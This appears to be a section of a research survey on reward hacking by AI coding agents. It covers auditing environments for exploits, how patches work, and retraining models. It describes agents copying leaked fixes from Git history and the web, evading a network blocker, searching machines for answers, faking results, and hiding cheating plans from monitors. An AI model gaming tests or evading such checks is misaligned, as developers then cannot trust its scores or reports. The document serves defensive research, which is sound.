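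Another check looks for tasks that are likely to provoke exploits because their tests contradict their instructions. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) has one agent turn the task description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another turn the tests into formal requirements. The proof checker Lean then verifies whether the two conflict. On tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, GPT-5.6 Sol working as an ordinary judge wrongly reported no conflict 39.8% of the time. SpecGuard did so 8.1% of the time, but reached no verdict on 34.9% of these tasks. It found slightly fewer conflicts than the judge did (57% against 60%), and its main advantage is that it less often wrongly reports that there is no conflict. Biyani and Dvijotham also note that the value of a proof depends on how accurately the task and its tests were translated.

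### Similar knowledge and greater ability

An audit works when the searcher is likely to try whatever the agent will later try. Two language models trained on much of the same code and documentation will tend to try the same tricks, so one can stand in for the other. The searcher also has instructions to look for exploits, so the results depend much less on its propensity to use them unprompted. An exploit that the agent would use once in 1,000 runs may turn up in the searcher's first few attempts.

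Designers of classical agents had no such stand-in to search for exploits in advance, because those agents had no prior knowledge that a stand-in could share. The closest match was another copy of the agent, trained from scratch. Even that was unreliable, since only one of three runs found the Q*bert bug.

An audit with one model can miss exploits that a stronger model finds. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had two Claude models attack the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An attack succeeded if the model's code change passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix. The older Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs and succeeded on 35 tasks (71%) in at least one run. An audit that finds no exploit therefore shows only that the model used did not find one in the number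 of attempts it made.

These percentages rely on a broad definition of an exploit, because a change can differ from the official fix and still be acceptable. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the problem description mentioned, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%, so the newer model still found two to three times as many. Both models had also seen part of the official fix. When Sonnet 5.5 had not seen any of it, 31% of the changes that passed the tests were the official fix itself, so an audit that counted every pass as an exploit would have raised many false alarms.

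A developer can partly make up for using a weaker model to search for exploits by giving it more information and more attempts. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) prepares for more capable agents by letting today's models read the scoring code and search for longer. This should help with exploits that the weaker model can recognise once it sees the code, but there is no guarantee for exploits that depend on an idea the weaker model would not have.

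### Whether prior knowledge makes exploits more predictable

Exploits that come from shared knowledge seem easier to list in advance. The same tricks recur across benchmarks and training experiments, and the eight classes of flaw covered every past incident that Wang and colleagues reviewed. But they derived the classes from those incidents and then directed BenchJack to look for them, so its findings were likely to fit. Some classes are also very broad. "Evaluation logic gaps" could include almost any scoring mistake, and someone who had listed it would not have foreseen an agent slowing down the reference program.

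A list of possible exploits also doesn't show how often agents will use them. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Rajan's searcher found exploits in 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. Rajan then examined 1,344 passing solutions from the five highest-scoring models whose work was available, and a series of checks by other models confirmed 12 of them as wrong, or 0.9%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since the first is a share of tasks and the second a share of solutions, and both are minimum figures. But they suggest that models trying to do the work seldom use the exploits that a determined searcher can find. The frequency depends on the model and the exploit, as the differences between exploit types in Roth and colleagues' games showed.

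For designers of a blank-slate agent, the main difficulty may be listing the possible exploits. Once they know of one that earns a high reward, they can expect the agent to use it if it finds it. With a language model, they also have to predict how likely the model is to use an exploit.

None of these studies tests the comparison directly. A direct test would have forecasters list the exploits they expect in a simulator and on an open computer, then count how many of the exploits that appear are on each list. Two forecasting failures suggest what the result might be. Baker and colleagues did not foresee box surfing at all. EleutherAI had a complete list of the exploits in its coding environment but still misjudged how readily Qwen 3 models would learn them.

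## What happens after an exploit is patched

A developer who has found an exploit can repair it in three ways:

- Close the exact flaw. If programs have been passing by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, the developer can make the scorer accept only plain numbers.
- Remove the resource that a whole class of exploits needs. If the answers are not on the machine and the agent can't write to the tests, it makes no difference which command the agent would have used to get at them.
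- Change the model's behaviour, through training or instructions, so that it uses fewer of the exploits it can find.

The effect of a patch depends on what the agent does in the runs where it would have used the closed exploit:

exploit rate after the patch = open + s × closed

Here "closed" is the share of runs that used the patched exploit before the patch, "open" is the share that used only other exploits, and s is the share of blocked runs that switch to another exploit. Suppose an agent used one exploit in 10% of runs and only other exploits in another 4%. After the developer patches the first exploit, the total share of runs that use any exploit falls from 14% to 4% if no blocked runs switch, and stays at 14% if they all do.

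For an agent without prior knowledge, s should be close to zero just after the patch, because the agent has learned only what scored well before and needs further training to find a new exploit. A language model may already know several alternatives and can try them within the same episode, so s can be high immediately. Removing a resource that several exploits share closes more of them at once and leaves fewer to switch to. Changing the model's behaviour can reduce its use of every exploit, including unknown ones, but all the flaws remain, and a less restrained model could still exploit them.

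### Two exploits in StarCraft

A clear classical example comes from small battles in the video game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan et al., 2019) introduced this test. By default, the agents earned points for damaging and killing enemy units, plus a bonus for winning. Some enemies were Protoss units, whose shields regenerate. Dharna and colleagues report that the agents learned to spare these enemies, wait for their shields to recover, and damage them again for more points.

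After the researchers patched this exploit, the agents found another. They left the area where the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over their units and fought competently for them. The researchers then changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene.

Learning to spare a weakened enemy doesn't help agents find the edge of the map, so they had to discover the second exploit through more training. It was probably not hard to find, because the agents could already move in any direction. Some would have wandered past the edge by chance, and the wins that followed would have reinforced the behavior. Dharna and colleagues don't say how many episodes this took.

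The order of events is also uncertain. Jakob Foerster, who described the second exploit, says it appeared in the first experiments that gave no points for intermediate progress. The test has such a setting, which gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Farming shields earns nothing in that setting, so switching to it may have been the patch. Alternatively, the two exploits may come from separate lines of work. Either way, a reward that measured winning correctly did not fix a flaw in the simulator.

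Some patches in classical reinforcement learning seem to have held. An agent playing Pokémon Red earned a reward for reaching screens it had not seen before, and it stayed near animated flowers and water, which kept producing slightly new images. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. The hide-and-seek agents, by contrast, went on to exploit the simulator's physics after researchers enclosed the arena. These anecdotes can't show how often a second exploit follows a patch.

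### Leaked fixes in coding environments

The documented cases for language models come mostly from software repair tasks, which developers build from real bugs in public projects. They take a copy of the project from just before the fix, give the agent the bug report, and check its work with tests that the real fix passes. The copy's Git history may still contain the later fix, and the public project on GitHub certainly does.

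Alibaba's Qwen team first applied the standard protection, removing the branches, tags and links to the online project through which an agent could reach the project's later history (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026). During later stages of reinforcement learning, agents began to reconnect their copy to GitHub, download the project again, or fetch its history with other tools. Agents need the network to read documentation and install packages, so instead of cutting it off, the team added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to a code repository and a word such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, and returns an explanation to the agent.

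The report plots SWE-bench Verified scores over the course of training with and without this blocker. With the blocker, the agent learned to work for longer, and its average run grew from 50 turns to 130. Without it, the agent became more capable and learned to retrieve known fixes with various Git commands, even though the developers had removed the obvious sources, so its scores reflect both coding ability and copying.

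The Qwen team says that its manual inspection of runs found reward hacking "effectively eliminated" after the rule was improved, but it doesn't say how many runs it inspected. The rule blocks one way of getting the fix, but the fix is still online and the agent is still connected. For example, the servers from which agents install software may host later releases of a package that contain the fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), also from the Qwen team, lists package archives among the places where coding agents look for fixes.

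Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, removed more of the resource. They were training a model with 27 billion parameters on several kinds of computer task, and found three kinds of leaked solution:

- In a repair task for the web framework Django, the model read the fix from the project's Git history.
- In a task that required writing a missing feature, it copied the finished code from a folder left over from building the software.
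- In another feature task, it recovered the code from a second source folder and then repaired the import errors that this caused.

In one early run, the model copied leaked code in 12.33% of its attempts at feature tasks, and these attempts made up 42.84% of those that earned a reward. Attempts that copied were about five times as likely to earn a reward as those that didn't. In initial screening, about 82% of the tasks had no success in eight attempts. As in the GRPO example, when honest attempts rarely succeed, an exploit can supply much of what the model learns from.

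Zhang and colleagues deleted the revealing history, the build folders, the installed copies of each project and the parallel source folders. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring. They do not report an exploit rate after these repairs, so it is unclear whether the model found other exploits.

### Scores after restricting access

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes how Cursor measured the effect of removing such leaks. An auditing model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without seeing which had passed. It classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved. Opus had found the fix on the public web in 57% of runs and in the project's Git history in 9%.

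Cursor then replaced each project's history with a single starting commit (a saved snapshot of the code) and blocked internet access except to approved package servers.

| Benchmark and model | Standard access | Restricted access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
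| SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

*Pass rates from Jain, with differences in percentage points. Both Opus models ran at their highest effort setting. Composer is Cursor's own model.*

Opus 4.8's score fell much less than the audit might suggest. If 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro were copied, copying accounted for about 55 of its 87 points, yet it lost only 14 when access was restricted. It could apparently pass roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it had copied the fix without copying it. It may have been able to solve those tasks all along, or it may have remembered the fixes from training. Copying an answer is therefore poor evidence that a model could not have worked it out.

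The repair also reduced the progress the benchmark seemed to show. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points with standard access and by 6 points with restricted access. Restricting access generally lowered GPT models' scores by less, between 1 and 4 points. Some of any drop may be because the restrictions also blocked legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

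The maintainers of SWE-bench had already patched part of this problem by removing future commit history from their task files, and they did more cleaning in early 2026. But Cursor was using copies made before the first fix. Unlike a game whose developers run every copy, a public benchmark can keep leaking answers through old copies for as long as people use them.

Agents can also find clues that a solution exists. One agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in `jq`, a program for processing data, using the version installed on the machine. The bug did not appear because that version was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began to search for the solution. Another agent found a web page that contained a benchmark's hidden tests and official fix. Deleting the Git history would not have stopped either search.

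### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Cursor's figures show how scores changed, but not how often agents tried something else. Thaman measured the exploit rates of 13 models from four companies before and after repairs. The benchmark has four families of tasks: processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs, and reconstructing damaged records. Each family has six steps, each with a standard and a harder version. The harder versions have more data, tighter limits and more misleading files, but offer the same exploits.

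| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
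| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

*Results from Thaman.*

All 13 models used more exploits on the hard versions. Successful runs without exploits took a median of 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones, so an exploit saved more work on the hard tasks. The increases for the two models that used no exploits on the standard tasks are small enough to be chance, but an increase across all 13 models is too consistent to be chance.

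The most common exploits involved skipping required work. In one task, an agent had to prepare data, train a model on it and report how well the model performed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the code that checked submissions and found that the script never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with plausible invented results.

Thaman also linked steps into chains of up to seven, with each step needing files from the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first scored on hidden data, whereas agents can check their own work in the first four. If the chance of an exploit were the same at each step, the rate would rise smoothly, so the jump needs an explanation like this if it is real. But each model attempted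 only five chains of each length, or 65 per length across all the models, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to about five chains with exploits.

The repairs were ordinary engineering. Thaman tried four measures separately and then together, from a starting exploit rate of 6.5%:

- Moving the scorer out of the agent's reach, with strict checks on the format of answers, lowered the rate to 3.8%.
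- Hiding files that the task didn't require lowered it to 4.1%.
- Verifying that each step had really been carried out lowered it to 4.4%.
- Randomising intermediate outputs, so that agents could not easily forge them, lowered it to 5.2%.

With all four in place, the rate was 0.8%, and task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. In the log task where o3 had copied a file of precomputed answers, it did the work itself once the file was gone.

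These figures also suggest that s, the share of blocked runs that switch to another exploit, is less than half. Most blocked agents seem to have gone back to honest work, and they had good reason to, because it usually succeeded. The separate reductions from the four measures add up to 8.5 percentage points, but the combined reduction was 5.7, evidently because several measures blocked the same exploits. If agents had nearly always switched, each measure would have achieved little by itself, and the combined reduction would have been much larger than the sum.

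The main weakness of this evidence is how exploits were detected. Thaman applied fixed rules to each run's log, and warns that these may miss new kinds of exploit. An agent that switches exploits after a patch is more likely than others to use one the rules don't cover. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had not flagged found no missed exploits, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate as high as about 6%, several times the 0.8% exploit rate that remained.

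### Can developers close exploits in advance?

One view is that the known classes of exploit are few enough to close before any agent starts work. Thaman's result supports this, and several groups now build environments accordingly. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own programs, treats everything the agent writes as potentially hostile. The scorer rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that can neither read the expected outputs nor change the reward. A run also gets no reward if tests fail to finish, so an agent can't gain by stopping them. During development, the benchmark's makers attacked their own scorers and added a new check after each successful attack.

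Other groups automate these rounds of attack and repair. In the system built by Zhong and colleagues, whose models had found exploits in 16% of command-line tasks, one model attacks the scorer and another edits it to block the attack. A third then tries to solve the task honestly, and the edit is kept only if that model succeeds. Without this check, the repairs could become so strict that they rejected honest work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* also has the attacker try again after each accepted repair, now able to read the new scoring code. This tests for other exploits that a knowledgeable agent might try next. Both systems stop when the attacker runs out of attempts, so they show only that an environment withstood that attacker.

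The opposing view is that a knowledgeable agent just moves to its next option after each repair. Rogero argues that agents often escalate when developers block one exploit, and cites the Qwen team's experience. Rogero also describes a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which the company fixed flaws its models had been exploiting during training and the models found a new route within days.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested what models do when every known way to look up the answer is blocked. Claude Opus 4.8 and eight other coding models each made three attempts at 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects. Gui had deleted the later Git history and blocked the network, so there was no answer to find. Nearly all the models looked for one anyway. They usually began with honest work and started searching when it stalled, first in the project's history, then in Git's internal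 storage, and finally across the rest of the machine. Such searches were rare on easy problems.

No search could have succeeded in this environment, so the models can't have learned to search there. Gui thinks they learned it in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, although Gui could not observe the training. Knowledge of software alone might also lead a model to search the same places.

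Some of the searches may have been innocent. Gui's most serious category includes listing installed packages and system folders, which a programmer might do to understand why a build fails. Gui also chose tasks difficult enough to provoke exploits, so the results are weak evidence of how often models search during ordinary work. But the models searched in the order that the "next option" view predicts, without any new training.

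The two views partly describe different situations. Thaman mainly counted what agents did when honest work was feasible, while Gui watched them on tasks where honest work often stalled. In both studies, removing the resource stopped agents from getting answers by the known routes, but agents in Gui's study still tended to look for shortcuts. Blocking the known routes may be enough for a developer who only wants accurate benchmark scores. Someone running an agent on a computer with private files has more to worry about, because a failed exploit can lead the agent to search more widely than it would have if the exploit had worked.

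On this evidence, removing resources works better than closing individual routes. The Qwen team had to add a second repair because the agent could still reach the public project after the first. How long a repair lasts depends on what else the agent can reach, and agents need access to many things to do useful work on open computers. Thaman expects such repairs to help less as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

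### Repairing the model

Changing the model's behaviour is the only repair that can cover exploits nobody has listed. Cheating rates fell between versions of Claude and Gemini, which suggests that this can work. But the two Claude 4.5 models Thaman tested, which used no exploits on standard tasks, still used a few on hard ones. Rogero reports a similar limit in Anthropic's experiments, where a model had learned to exploit its training environments. Training on human feedback then removed the resulting misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

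Rogero describes how developers use one model to read another's reasoning and flag plans to cheat. This helps with detection, but when developers also punish the flagged reasoning during training, models can learn to hide their plans and keep cheating. In a method called inoculation prompting, developers instead tell the model during training that exploits are acceptable. The model then learns exploits as something it was permitted to do, and misbehaves less elsewhere. The method has known gaps, and researchers don't fully understand why it works.

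Prohibitions in a prompt take less work but are weaker, as METR's tests of o3 showed. Hu and colleagues, in their study of how exploits spread between agents, questioned a model trained under such a prohibition. It could still identify the exploits as reward hacking, but it described its own use of them as a way of preventing reward hacking. The prohibition had changed how the model explained its behaviour more than the behaviour itself. A more specific rule might work better, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) was designed to compare general requests not to cheat with prompts that hint at or forbid a known flaw. Even if such a rule were fully effective, it would cover only flaws the developer already knew about.

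Patching the environment also doesn't undo what the model has already learned. Zhang and colleagues saw this with a different problem, a lenient grader that gave high rewards to runs full of malformed commands. One run got full marks despite 90 rejected commands in 144 turns, and within a few training steps every run of that type contained such errors. The researchers went back to a version of the model saved at step 70 and added a small penalty for each error, but performance began to decline again by step 146. They then went back to step 130 and shortened the runs, but training collapsed again at step 187. When they went back to step 170 and ended any run at its first malformed command, with no reward, training was stable until at least step 270.

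The malformed commands were a defect that the grader tolerated, so this is not quite a case of reward hacking, but it does show two practical difficulties. A bad habit may still earn a net reward under a mild penalty, and a model saved shortly before a collapse may already have the habit. Zhang and colleagues changed the penalty, the length of runs and the starting point at different times, so the record can't show which change mattered most.

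### Whether publishing an exploit teaches later models

Published accounts of exploits can end up in the training data of later models. The closest evidence of the effect comes from the experiments with synthetic documents, in which several models trained on descriptions of exploits began to use them during reinforcement learning.

The claim that an ordinary research paper or blog post would have the same effect is still an inference. The models in the experiments were trained on tens of thousands of documents about a few tricks, whereas a real exploit might appear in a handful of pages among trillions of words. The experiments also rewarded the exploits that the documents described. A direct test, which no one has yet done, would train two copies of a model, one with the published accounts of an exploit and one without, and compare their first-attempt rates.

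The effect probably depends on what the publication contains. Another description of a familiar trick should add little for a strong model, but the location of a particular benchmark's answers should add more, because the model couldn't work it out from general software knowledge. Complete records of agents cheating may be riskier than descriptions, since fewer than 200 worked examples were enough to start exploits in the *Countdown-Code* experiments. Gui has released the agents' full records from *Coding or Cheating?* for other researchers to study. A developer that later trained on them without filtering could teach its model where to search.

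A model with web access can use a publication that wasn't in its training data. The agent that found a page with hidden tests and the official fix, for example, learned what it needed during the task. There is direct evidence that published answers help such agents cheat, and the effect starts as soon as the page is online.

Publication also helps people repair environments. After users reviewed Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 28 of its 89 tasks were revised. BenchJack's list of flaws depends on reports of past incidents. Thaman's compromise is to publish the tasks, logs and detection rules but require an access agreement for some of the scoring code and hidden data. This withholds the details that an agent could use directly but still lets other developers learn which kinds of flaw to look for.
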